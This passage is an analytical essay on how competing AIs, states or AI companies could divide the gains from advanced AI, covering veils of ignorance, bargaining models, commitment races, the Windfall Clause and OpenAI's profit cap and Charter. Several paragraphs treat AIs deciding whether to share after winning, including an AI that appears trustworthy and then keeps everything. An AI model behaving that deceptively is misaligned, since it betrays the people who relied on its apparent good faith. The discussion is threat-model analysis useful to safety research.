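One reply is that the parties should agree while neither knows which of them will be the millionaire. Another appeals to reciprocity. Oesterheld's paper is about superrationality, the idea that when agents reason alike, one agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that the others will cooperate too. A strong AI might get nothing back from a weak one it helps, but its decision to help is evidence that even stronger AIs elsewhere, reasoning the same way, will take its goals into account.

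This gives a strong AI some reason to be generous, but only if it cares about what happens in those other places and believes that its decisions correlate with decisions there. If an AI already knows it is the strongest, its decisions may correlate mainly with those of others in the same position, and so would be evidence only about how the strong treat the weak. Oesterheld also thinks that superrationality has few implications for dealings between agents on Earth, who usually have better evidence about what the others will do.

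He also argues that agents should not favour their own values when they compromise. Suppose two agents in identical positions can each either take 10 for themselves or give 12 to the other. If both weight their own values at 0.6 and the other's at 0.4, both take the 10, because 0.6 × 10 is more than 0.4 × 12. With impartial weights, both give, and each gets 12. The example shows why the two should maximise the same function. But the parties to a merger do that whatever weights they choose, so the argument gives a stronger party no reason to accept equal ones.

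Oesterheld also allows impartial weights to be unequal. He prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain compared with no compromise, and suggests that gains should probably be proportional to the resources each value system contributes. Either rule would reward gathering resources before a merger. The first amounts to splitting the surplus, which led to more arms than any other formula in the land example. Weights that produce the desired gains may not exist. If three players with linear tastes divide cakes of two flavours, maximising a weighted sum of their utilities generally gives all of each flavour to one player, so at least one player gets nothing.

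Oesterheld's case for keeping weights fixed is stronger, and he illustrates it with a cake machine. Agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite taste. Tomorrow each will control half of a machine that makes only one flavour, but today neither knows which. Each will be able to send some cake to itself or 20% more to the other. Suppose the two flavours are equally likely, the basic amount is one cake, and a cake is worth 2 to an agent in its favourite flavour and 1 in the other. If the machine turns out to make vanilla, the results are:

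| Rule | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | What each expects beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Weights reset once the flavour is known | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Equal weights fixed beforehand | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Before they know which flavour the machine makes, both agents prefer equal weights fixed in advance. Once they learn that it makes vanilla, agent 1 would do better with new weights or no deal at all. Oesterheld recommends that agents be updateless, meaning they keep following the policy they would have chosen before learning their situation. An updateless agent 1 would send its cake to agent 2 without anyone forcing it to.

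The same reasoning could lead an AI that has pulled ahead to accept equal weights, if it would have accepted them before it knew it would pull ahead. But an AI that is not updateless when it learns of its lead has no such reason. Oesterheld sees this danger too, and advises persuading agents to become updateless before they learn anything that would shift the weights in their favour.

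## Splits agreed behind a veil of ignorance

Parties can agree on a split behind a thick or thin veil of ignorance. Behind a thick veil, the parties do not know who they are, so the paperclip AI does not know whether it wants paperclips or thumbtacks. Behind a thin veil, each party knows its own goals and holdings but not who will win.

### Not knowing who you are

In 1953 Harsanyi described a thick veil, behind which a chooser knows what everyone wants but not which of them it will be, and assumes an equal chance of being each. The economist William Vickrey had made a similar argument in 1945. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* explains that the chooser then values any arrangement at the average of everyone's utilities. With two AIs that average is ½U₁ + ½U₂, so the chooser picks equal weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*,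 call this result the impartial-observer theorem and distinguish it from Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which allows unequal weights.

The veil does not provide a common scale for the utilities. For the two AIs that divided 100 units of matter, Harsanyi's chooser would give A 91 units and B 9 if it took their utility functions as stated.

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a veil that hides more than Harsanyi's, although both hide who the chooser is. Philosophers often call Rawls's veil thick and Harsanyi's thin for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes Rawls's thought experiment, in which the parties do not know their own values, their place in society or the odds of ending up in any particular position. They therefore compare arrangements by how much each provides of the things that almost any plan requires, such as rights, opportunities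 and income. Rawls argued that they should follow the maximin rule and choose the arrangement whose worst outcome is least bad. For AIs, these goods might be matter and energy. Maximin would divide them equally unless an unequal division left the poorer AI with more.

Harsanyi considered maximin irrational. A maximin chooser prefers a gamble that pays 0.01 or 1 to one that pays 0 or 100, because its worst payoff is higher. Rawls agreed that the rule is usually bad. He defended it for a choice that people make once and cannot renegotiate, when it guarantees them something they can live with and the alternatives might not.

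Either chooser would reject a rule that rewards arms, because such a rule leaves each party with 25 instead of 50 in the contest for a prize of 100. Either might still want to reward useful investment, because a larger total can leave even the poorer party better off.

But real AIs know what they want, so their agreement behind a veil would be hypothetical, and a common objection to Rawls is that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. Rawls replied that he meant the agreement only to show people what their own convictions about justice imply, not to create new obligations. This reply does not apply to a paperclip maximiser, which has no convictions about justice. Rawls also assumed that a sense of justice would lead people to comply, an assumption the game theorist Ken Binmore refused to make.

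### Not knowing who will win

The economist James Buchanan replaced Rawls's formal veil with the real uncertainty people have about future circumstances when they choose a constitution, according to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013).

A blogger at Econlib (2010) objected that most constitutional rules permanently lock in existing political advantages. Buchanan's veil allows this because it hides only the future. As Econlib notes, Buchanan does not tell a king to forget that he is king, but looks for rules that everyone, including the king, can reasonably expect to benefit from. In *Veilonomics*, Voigt (2015) surveyed theory, experiments and other evidence on both kinds of veil, including the idea that thicker veils lead to more redistribution, and found the central conjectures unsatisfactory.

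Forethought applies a thin veil to the United States and China. In its model, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take almost everything, unless they make a deal first. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both sides agree on the odds, and each values r units of resources at log₁₀(r), so an increase from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as one from 1,000 to 10,000.

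A side that would win with probability p has an expected utility of

p × log₁₀(10,000) + (1 − p) × log₁₀(1) = 4p

A guaranteed 10^(4p) units would give it the same utility. At even odds that is 10², or 100 units, so each side would much rather have 5,000 for certain than take the gamble. The surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received just enough to give up the gamble:

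10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Leader's odds | Leader values the gamble at | Other side values it at | Surplus | Does an even split suit both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% | Yes |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 84% | Yes |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% | Yes |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% | No |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% | No |

The leader prefers an even split to the gamble until its odds of winning reach about 92%, when the gamble becomes worth 5,000 units to it. An even split therefore suits both sides as long as each side's odds are between about 8% and 92%. If the leader's odds were 99%, the two could still make a deal, but the leader would demand at least 91% of the resources.

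Within that range, an even split is both accumulation-neutral and voluntary. When the parties cared only about the average outcome, this was possible at every level of strength only if war would destroy half the prize. Here, the fear of losing almost everything has a similar effect. Under the contest formula, a side would need about twelve times its rival's arms to exceed 92%, although a single unit of arms would still be enough against an unarmed rival.

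Forethought's deal leaves the two countries as separate powers. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, suggested that they build one "consensus" superintelligence instead. Another commenter pointed out that this is essentially a values handshake. With these utility functions, each country's weight in the merged agent would equal its share, so an agent that gave the American function a weight of 0.6 would devote 6,000 of the 10,000 units to American goals.

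### Why waiting costs more than it gains

Forethought also shows that the expected surplus shrinks as the sides wait. The odds will move as news arrives, but if both sides reason well from the same information, neither can expect them to rise or fall on average, because both would already have adjusted for any change they expected.

Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning, and next year's news will move that to either 61% or 99%, with equal probability. If the sides always divide the surplus equally, the results are:

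| When they sign | Surplus | Leader gets | Other side gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, at 80% | 8,409 | 5,789 | 4,211 |
| Next year, at 61% | 9,688 | 5,120 | 4,880 |
| Next year, at 99% | 879 | 9,560 | 440 |

The surplus rises by about 1,300 units if the news evens the odds and falls by about 7,500 if it favours the leader, so the average surplus next year is only 5,284.

The leader may still prefer to wait. Because its utility is logarithmic, an even chance of 5,120 or 9,560 units is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 6,996, more than the 5,789 it would get now. Waiting is worth only 1,466 to the weaker side, compared with 4,211 now. Forethought answers that the weaker side can offer the leader a larger share to sign early. For example, both would rather have a 7,500–2,500 split today than wait.

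This rescues the early deal, but it also increases the reward for being ahead. The leader gets 7,500 units instead of 5,789 because it has the option to wait. The argument also requires both sides to have the same information. A leader that privately knows its lead is about to grow has more to gain by waiting, and its rival may not be able to tell whether it is bluffing.

### How much depends on the utility function

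The large surplus comes from logarithmic utility. Other utility functions give different results with the same gamble:

| Utility of r units | Value of the gamble at even odds | Surplus at even odds | Highest odds at which the leader accepts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| log₁₀(r) | 100 | 98% | 92% |
| √r | 2,550 | 49% | 70% |
| r | 5,000 | 0% | 50% |

With linear utility, splitting the resources creates no surplus, and an even split is acceptable to both sides only at even odds, when they are indifferent between it and the gamble. A leader with a 60% chance of winning values the gamble at 6,000 units and refuses 5,000. A party whose utility rises faster than its resources is even less willing to share. If its utility is r², it values a gamble at even odds at 7,071 units, so two such parties would rather gamble than take 5,000 each. *Even if we lose, we win* likewise concludes that an AI with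 this kind of utility function would not cooperate at all.

The logarithmic result also depends on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, the leader would accept half only if its chance of winning was about 85% or less. If the loser kept nothing, its utility would be minus infinity, and each side would accept even a tiny guaranteed share unless it was certain to win.

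States may well value resources roughly logarithmically, at least for their own security and comfort, but an AI that only counts paperclips values them linearly. Behind a thin veil, such an AI has no reason to share unless sharing also increases the total. With the two star systems, for example, linear AIs would both accept a merger as long as neither had more than a two-thirds chance of winning both systems in a war.

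### The reward for strength before signing

A thin veil hides who will win but not who is more likely to. If the split depends on the odds at signing, each side has a reason to improve its odds first. How strong that reason is depends on the formula. In Forethought's model, the leader would receive:

| Leader's odds at signing | Surplus units divided equally | Nash solution | Split by the odds | Equal gains in utility |
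|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 60% | 5,106 | 5,940 | 6,000 | 8,632 |
| 80% | 5,789 | 7,850 | 8,000 | 9,960 |
| 90% | 6,989 | 8,850 | 9,000 | 9,994 |

Dividing the surplus units equally barely rewards a small lead. Nash's solution gives almost the same result as a values handshake based on the odds of winning. Equalising the gains in utility, as split-the-surplus does, gives the leader far more, because a side that is likely to lose gains a lot of utility from its first few units and so gets very few of them.

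To avoid a race to gather resources before the signing, the parties would have to agree on an even split in advance or sign before either expects the talks. The second option is as hard as choosing a reference date that nobody anticipates.

### Disagreement and regret

Forethought assumes that the sides agree on the odds. With logarithmic utility, they can still reach a deal when both are very overconfident. If each gives itself a 90% chance of winning, each values the gamble at 3,981 units, so together they need less than 8,000 of the 10,000 units. If each gives itself 95%, they need 12,619 and cannot agree. With square-root utility, a deal becomes impossible once both are more than about 70% confident.

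Even when a deal is possible, confident sides may prefer to bet on their relative strength, as they can under Critch's theorem. For example, each side might think it has an 80% chance of coming out ahead. Each would then value a deal that gives the leader 8,000 units and the other side 2,000 at 6,063 units, which is more than a guaranteed 5,000.

A side might also regret the deal because it reasoned badly when it agreed. Forethought does not count regret alone as a flaw, since one of the two sides will usually wish afterwards that it had gambled, just as a homeowner whose house never burned down did not make a mistake by insuring it. But a side might trade away its claim to vast resources because it could not imagine a use for them, and only later think of several. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where people received vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most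 quickly sold them for trivial sums, and a few insiders ended up with much of that wealth.

In the model, this could happen to a side that signed because its utility was logarithmic, then decided after reflection that it should be linear. If that side was the leader, it would think it had given up too much. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim, or letting a future AI cancel deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. A cap leaves most of the prize for the winner, so most of the reason to race remains. A right to cancel would give the side that pulled ahead a reason to argue that it had been unwise to sign.

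### Sharing without having signed

Some writers on decision theory think that AIs could honor a deal they would have made before they knew who would win, even if they never actually made it. In *Even if we lose, we win*, Alice and Bob each have $10, and a fair coin decides which of them gets another $10. Both have logarithmic utility, so each values the gamble the same as having about $14.14 for certain. If the winner always paid the loser $5, each would have $15 for certain. The post argues that if they know each other's source code, the winner can still make this payment after the coin has landed.

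If the coin is biased, the post proposes that the winner give the loser a share proportional to the loser's odds of winning. It applies this rule to humanity's chance of building an AI that shares human values. If that chance is 10%, and the alternative is a paperclip maximiser with logarithmic utility, then whichever AI is built should use 10% of its resources for human values and 90% for paperclips. The proposal still rewards strength, because shares follow the odds. The paperclip maximiser might also later conclude that the true chance was far below 10%, because people would have tried the same flawed plans in almost every version of history.

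Tamsin Leake, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a related procedure for company heads who are racing to build superintelligence. Alice and Bob run rival companies, and each fears that slowing down would let the other win. But racing makes it more likely that the winner will build an uncontrolled AI that kills everyone. Under Leake's procedure, each of them slows down, and whoever still wins tells their AI to serve a mixture of Alice's and Bob's values. The mixture depends on how often each would have succeeded and how likely both were to have followed the procedure.

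Suppose the chances are:

| | Alice's AI wins | Bob's AI wins | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Alice races alone | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| Both race | 30% | 30% | 40% |

If both follow the procedure, they split the universe equally whoever wins, so each expects 45% of it. If Alice races and plans to keep everything, Bob's AI can tell and gives her nothing when it wins. She then expects only 42%, so she should slow down. But if racing alone would give her a 50% chance, she should race, unless she is especially afraid of disaster or of ending up with nothing. Leake grants that someone who is certain her AI will be safe at any speed has no reason to slow down.

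Weighting the mixture by how often each side would have won still rewards strength. Leake also gives a more general version, in which the winner's AI chooses whatever weights create the best incentives without making threats. These weights need not match the odds of winning, but both sides would have to predict them.

The procedure also depends on how well the winner's AI can judge whether the loser would have shared. In Forethought's model at even odds, suppose the AI is equally likely to misjudge a party that would have shared and one that would not. With logarithmic utility, a party is better off being willing to share if the AI is right more than about 54% of the time. With square-root utility, the threshold is about 71%. With linear utility, a party has no reason to prefer sharing even if the AI predicts perfectly.

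A superintelligence might judge human company heads that accurately, but humans would find it much harder to judge a superintelligence. Suppose people hold back because a rival AI seems likely to share later. If they would have held back whether or not it would actually share, the AI does better to look trustworthy and then keep everything. It has a reason to share only if people can distinguish an AI that will share from one that only appears willing to.

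The winner also needs a decision theory under which it should honor the split. Under causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what the action itself causes, an AI that has already won should keep everything. Commenters on *Even if we lose, we win* disagreed about whether an uncontrolled AI would reason this way. One argued that an AI that starts with causal decision theory would not adopt a theory that requires honoring deals that predate the AI. Another expected AIs to learn a more cooperative way of reasoning from human habits such as voting.

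### Racing to choose the veil

The AI researcher Richard Ngo arrived at a thick veil by a different route. He listed a series of ways for ideal agents to merge, each meant to fix a problem with the one before:

| What guides the merged agent | Problem |
|---|---|
| A weighted sum of utilities, with weights set by bargaining | Not Pareto optimal if the parties have different beliefs |
| Weights that shift towards the party whose beliefs predict better | Misses trades with agents in other possible universes |
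| Bargained weights, subject to commitments that earlier versions of each party would have made | Parties race to make the earliest commitments |
| Commitments the parties would have made without knowing who they were or what they valued | Once the veil hides everything about them, it is unclear what beliefs they should use |
| The same commitments, based on starting beliefs that nobody chose for their own advantage and that many agents can easily identify | Far too much to compute |

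One missed trade involves a paperclip maximiser in a universe where staples are much easier to make. It could make staples there, and in return staple maximisers could make paperclips in universes where paperclips are easier to make. The paperclip maximiser has to be updateless to do this.

Racing to commit is itself dangerous. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore whether someone's past misconduct produced their current options. If two such agents are dividing 100 units and one irrevocably commits to refusing anything less than 90, the other does best by accepting 10. Each therefore wants to commit first, perhaps before it has thought carefully. If both commit to 90 at the same time, they fight. Even defensive commitments can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each modify themselves to punish bullies severely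 but define bullying slightly differently.

A rule that ignores arms can therefore still reward whoever commits first. One suggested remedy is to make every commitment provisional for a fixed period, after which each party can confirm or withdraw it based on what the others do. This could create new races over the final decisions, but they may be easier to manage.

Ngo hoped that agents behind a thick veil would reject destructive races, since any of them might turn out to be a victim. A commenter replied that agents could instead race to choose the veil. If there were five obvious candidates, each slightly better for some agents than for others, an agent could commit early to accepting only the one that favours it. For example, when A and B divide 100 units of matter, A gets 91 under Harsanyi's veil and probably about 50 under Rawls's, so A has a reason to commit to Harsanyi's and B to Rawls's.

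The commenter also doubted that a thick veil would rule out aggressive commitments. Someone behind the veil might turn out to be a powerful agent that values extra resources enormously, such as one whose utility grows exponentially with the number of paperclips. If the chooser adds up utilities, as Harsanyi's does, that agent's possible gains could outweigh everyone else's losses, and the chooser would let it take what it wants.

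Ngo answered that this would be the best outcome. The commenter disagreed, because a person who wants there to be happy people does not want all resources to become paperclips, however much a paperclip maximiser would value them. Their underlying disagreement was about how to compare different agents' utilities, which a veil of ignorance does not settle. Range normalisation would stop an exponential utility function from counting for more just because its numbers are large, but the parties would have to agree on it before they knew which of them it would favour.

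## Windfall-style commitments: promising part of the prize before anyone has won it

Under a windfall-style commitment, a party promises to share the proceeds if it wins, but keeps its own goals and control of its own actions. It can make this promise alone and without comparing anyone's utilities, whereas a merger needs at least two willing parties. The recipients may be its rivals or people who never took part in the race.

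### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal is for companies. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested that AI companies commit early to donating part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits they could earn only through fundamental breakthroughs in AI. The money would benefit humanity broadly, for instance by supporting people who had lost their jobs to automation. How much a company owes depends on its annual profits as a fraction of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. As with an income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket:

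| Profits as a fraction of gross world product | Rate on profits in this bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion. That comes to $24 billion plus $464 billion, or $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits. The 1% bracket raises little money, but it lets a company show that it means to pay and tests the arrangement before the large sums fall due.

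O'Keefe and colleagues also estimated what this promise would have cost a company in 2019. If the company were certain to owe $488 billion every year once the windfall arrived, the promise would have a present cost of about $65 billion, discounting at 10% a year. With a 1% chance of such profits, the expected cost falls to $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

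The low expected cost also matters legally. Managers of American companies must act in the company's interests, but courts give them wide discretion over donations and judge a decision by its prospects at the time rather than its outcome. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. In hindsight, that was excessive pay for running a company worth about $100 million, but the grant was reasonable when Facebook made it.

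This argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. If the chance of a windfall were 50%, the same promise would cost more than $32 billion, even before accounting for the shorter wait, and shareholders would have better grounds to object. A company therefore has to sign while success still looks unlikely.

The promise has a low expected cost only because the windfall is unlikely. Whatever the odds, the company in the example gives up about a tenth of any windfall. An investor who buys its shares mainly for the chance of a windfall therefore loses about a tenth of what that chance is worth, which may matter a great deal to them.

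O'Keefe and colleagues grant that taxing windfall profits might be better overall, but point out that the Clause needs only the consent of individual companies and can send money across borders. They also worry that companies would escape their obligations through contractual loopholes or creative accounting. Profits are also an imperfect measure of power. A company that spends nearly all its revenue on research and computing may report little profit, and so owe nothing, while its lead grows.

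### What a promise does to the race

In the contest for a prize of 100, each side holds 25 units of arms and nets 25. Suppose both sides now commit a fraction t of the prize to equal division. They compete only for the rest, so party 1 ends up with

100(1 − t) × g₁ / (g₁ + g₂) + 50t − g₁

and each side arms at 25(1 − t). If t is ½, each holds 12.5 units, and the total waste falls from 50 to 25. This is Skaperdas's mixed rule with γ equal to 1 − t, so the arms disappear only if the parties commit the entire prize.

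If party 1 alone promises to divide half of its winnings equally, winning everything leaves it with 75, and party 2 gets 25 even if it loses. The difference between winning and losing is then 75 for both of them, so both cut their arms to 18.75. But party 2 gets all the benefit. The table also shows what happens if the promised half goes to outsiders:

| Who promises half | Who receives it | Arms (party 1, party 2) | Net payoff (party 1, party 2) | Outsiders get |
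|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 25, 25 | 25, 25 | 0 |
| Both | The two parties equally | 12.5, 12.5 | 37.5, 37.5 | 0 |
| Party 1 only | The two parties equally | 18.8, 18.8 | 18.8, 43.8 | 0 |
| Both | Outsiders | 12.5, 12.5 | 12.5, 12.5 | 50 |
| Party 1 only | Outsiders | 11.1, 22.2 | 5.6, 44.4 | 16.7 |

A selfish party would not make the first promise, and would not match a rival's promise either, because 43.8 is more than 37.5. Both would be better off if both promised, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The parties could escape it by making each promise conditional on the other. One party can make a windfall commitment alone, but a selfish party has reason to make one only as part of an agreement.

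If both sides make promises to outsiders, arms fall just as much, but the parties give away more than they save. If only party 1 promises, winning is worth half as much to it as to its rival, so it arms less and wins only a third of the time. To avoid this outcome, O'Keefe and colleagues require that signatories stay competitive with companies that have not signed and always gain by earning more. But rates low enough to meet those requirements do little to slow a race. If both sides gave away a tenth of the prize, each would still hold 22.5 units of arms.

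These figures also assume that a party places no value on what it gives away. If each side instead promises half its winnings to a cause of its own, and values that cause as much as its own gains, winning is still worth 100 to each and both arm as before.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI adopted a stricter commitment than the Windfall Clause and later dropped it. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It could not raise enough in donations, so it created a "capped-profit" subsidiary under the nonprofit's control (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could receive returns up to a limit, and everything above that would go to the nonprofit.

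OpenAI's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post, chief executive Sam Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in single digits. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes Altman's reasoning from 2020. He thought a company that built AGI might capture all the future value in the universe, and that one group of investors should not have it.

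Investors gave up all returns above the cap, compared with at most half under the Windfall Clause, so they had no financial reason to want the company to win more than that. But the excess went to OpenAI's own nonprofit, not to rivals or an independent body, so the people running the organisation could still value every extra dollar. The cap could therefore reduce the investors' incentive to race without reducing OpenAI's. OpenAI also warned in the announcement that it might update its implementation "as the world changes".

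In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. OpenAI (2024) later argued that it needed far more, and that investors providing capital on this scale wanted conventional shares. In a letter published by OpenAI (2025) in May, Altman put the need at hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong companies. According to Fortune (2025), he also told reporters that demand for AI had exceeded expectations and that better access to capital would make acquisitions easier.

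The two reasons are hard to reconcile. If many companies share the market, returns are less likely to reach the cap, so keeping it should cost investors little. Investors who insist on removing it presumably think very large returns are still possible. They may also have disliked the complexity, since shares with individually negotiated limits are hard to value and trade.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the company. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

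OpenAI has not published the details of the old caps, so nobody outside can compare the two arrangements exactly. As an illustration, suppose the caps of all investors and employees had added up to $1 trillion. Leaving aside the nonprofit's small earlier shareholding, it would have received:

| Total paid out to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
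|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit gains from the change if OpenAI is moderately successful, but loses heavily if the company achieves the kind of success the cap was meant for. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain called the result a loss for the public unless the new stake is worth as much as the old rights, which the group thought unlikely.

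The Foundation's warrant in the new arrangement still resembles a windfall commitment. It is a right to obtain more shares at a set price, and it pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price exceeds that threshold, the more shares the Foundation gets. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, so the threshold is about $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant could bring. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation, whose safety committee can halt the release of a model, a reason to favour speed over caution.

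By the end of 2025, the Foundation's interests were worth about $167 billion, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. It awarded about $41 million in grants that year. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health research and to protection against the risks of AI. In May 2026 it pledged another $250 million to help workers and economies adjust to AI, as Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026) reports. These sums are fixed, so they do not grow automatically with the company's profits as payments under the Windfall Clause would.

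### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI also made a promise about the race itself in its 2018 Charter. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. In 2019 OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing.

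Keeping this promise could end a race at its most dangerous point, but the promise does not fix anyone's share. The project that is ahead gains OpenAI's help, so the rule still rewards being ahead. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is value-aligned, which gives it an easy way to keep competing.

The promise once had some contractual backing. The capped-profit company's operating agreement, quoted in Not For Private Gain, put the mission and the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. During the 2025 restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to adopt the Charter as its principles. Not For Private Gain welcomed this, but noted that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. The group also asked OpenAI to publish any information on how it would carry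 out the promise.

In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles that do not include the promise, as Euronews (2026) also reported. Altman expected that OpenAI would at times need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could involve similar cooperation, but it does not commit OpenAI to giving up the lead. Under another principle, adaptability, OpenAI will be open about when and why its principles change.

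OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter, which was still on its website in June 2026, but its public position has moved further from standing aside for a single leading project. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on November 30, 2026, proposes shared safety standards and describes commercial competition as a way to prevent a concentration of power. That concern is reasonable, since helping the leader could leave one company in control of AGI, but relying on competition to address it is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop competing.

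### Microsoft's rights and the arrival of AGI

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, also accepted a windfall-style limit. It financed OpenAI from 2019 in return for commercial rights to its technology that excluded AGI. As Fortune (2024) explained, investors would therefore receive none of the financial benefits of AGI.

The contract needed a test for AGI, and the two companies had opposite interests in the result. OpenAI would gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft by denying it. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the changes:

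| Date | What AGI would change | Test for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft's rights would not cover it | No precise public test |
| 2023 | As before | Reportedly, systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's revenue payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights would end, but Microsoft could use later models until 2032 | OpenAI declares it and independent experts verify the claim |
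| April 2026 | OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 regardless | None for payments |

The $100 billion in the 2023 test was the maximum that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive under their caps. This threshold made AGI easier to identify in a contract, but it also meant Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay those investors in full.

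In the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI (2025) gave up the most important part of the original limit by letting Microsoft use models developed after AGI. In February 2026 the companies stated that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would no longer depend on its "technology progress". In September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, he said he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but that this no longer triggered anything in the contract.

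The companies removed the trigger less than five months before OpenAI's president said the event had happened. This looks like a promise that lapsed just as it was about to matter, but the timing does not prove why the companies removed it. Both companies also gained from the new terms. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider and got a limit on its total payments to Microsoft. Microsoft no longer had to share revenue with OpenAI, and the payments it received no longer depended on a disputed definition.

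### Who could hold OpenAI to its promises

The public was supposed to benefit from the profit cap, but it was not a party to the contracts. OpenAI and its investors could therefore agree to replace the cap, just as OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite the AGI terms. Two equally strong rivals who promise to share with each other are better protected, because each can refuse to release the other from the promise.

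The attorneys general were the main outsiders with power to object, because OpenAI's nonprofit was a charity. OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control and did not mention the Charter. Reports at the time valued the nonprofit's prospective stake at about $30 billion. By October 2025, the attorneys general had obtained 20 concessions, including the nonprofit's power over safety decisions. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, failed because he sued too late, and that his lawyer planned to appeal.

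Some critics thought the original arrangement had already failed. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, quoted in Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), said that OpenAI had put commerce ahead of safety while the nonprofit was still in control. On that view, a promise about profits does little to change how a company races. OpenAI argues that it could not have stayed at the frontier without the capital that ordinary shares brought in. Party 1 faces the same disadvantage in the contest when it alone promises half its winnings to outsiders.

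The early promises had some value. OpenAI's nonprofit reportedly held only about 2% of the equity in 2023, but its right to everything above the cap gave it a much stronger claim than that stake alone when OpenAI restructured. It ended up with 26%, although it is hard to tell how much of that came from the old promise because the attorneys general were also involved.

This is only one case, and OpenAI had said from the start that its structure might change. But rivals who expect such changes will discount each other's promises. Suppose both sides promise to divide half the prize equally, and each thinks the promises have only an even chance of holding. Each then arms as if they had committed a quarter of the prize, and holds 18.75 units instead of the 12.5 it would hold if it were sure of the promises.

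## Whether agreed shares survive when one side grows stronger

When two rivals are equally strong, each can hold the other to a promise by threatening to retaliate. That protection weakens once one grows stronger, because the stronger side can then demand new terms. Its rival can anticipate this, so a fixed split may break down while the two are still equal.

### Why the declining side may attack

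Suppose two AIs, A and B, have resources worth 100 to divide today and will have another 1,000 to divide later. A war would destroy a fifth of everything, and the winner would take the rest. B has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but only a 20% chance once A has grown. If B attacks now, it expects

0.5 × 0.8 × 1,100 = 440

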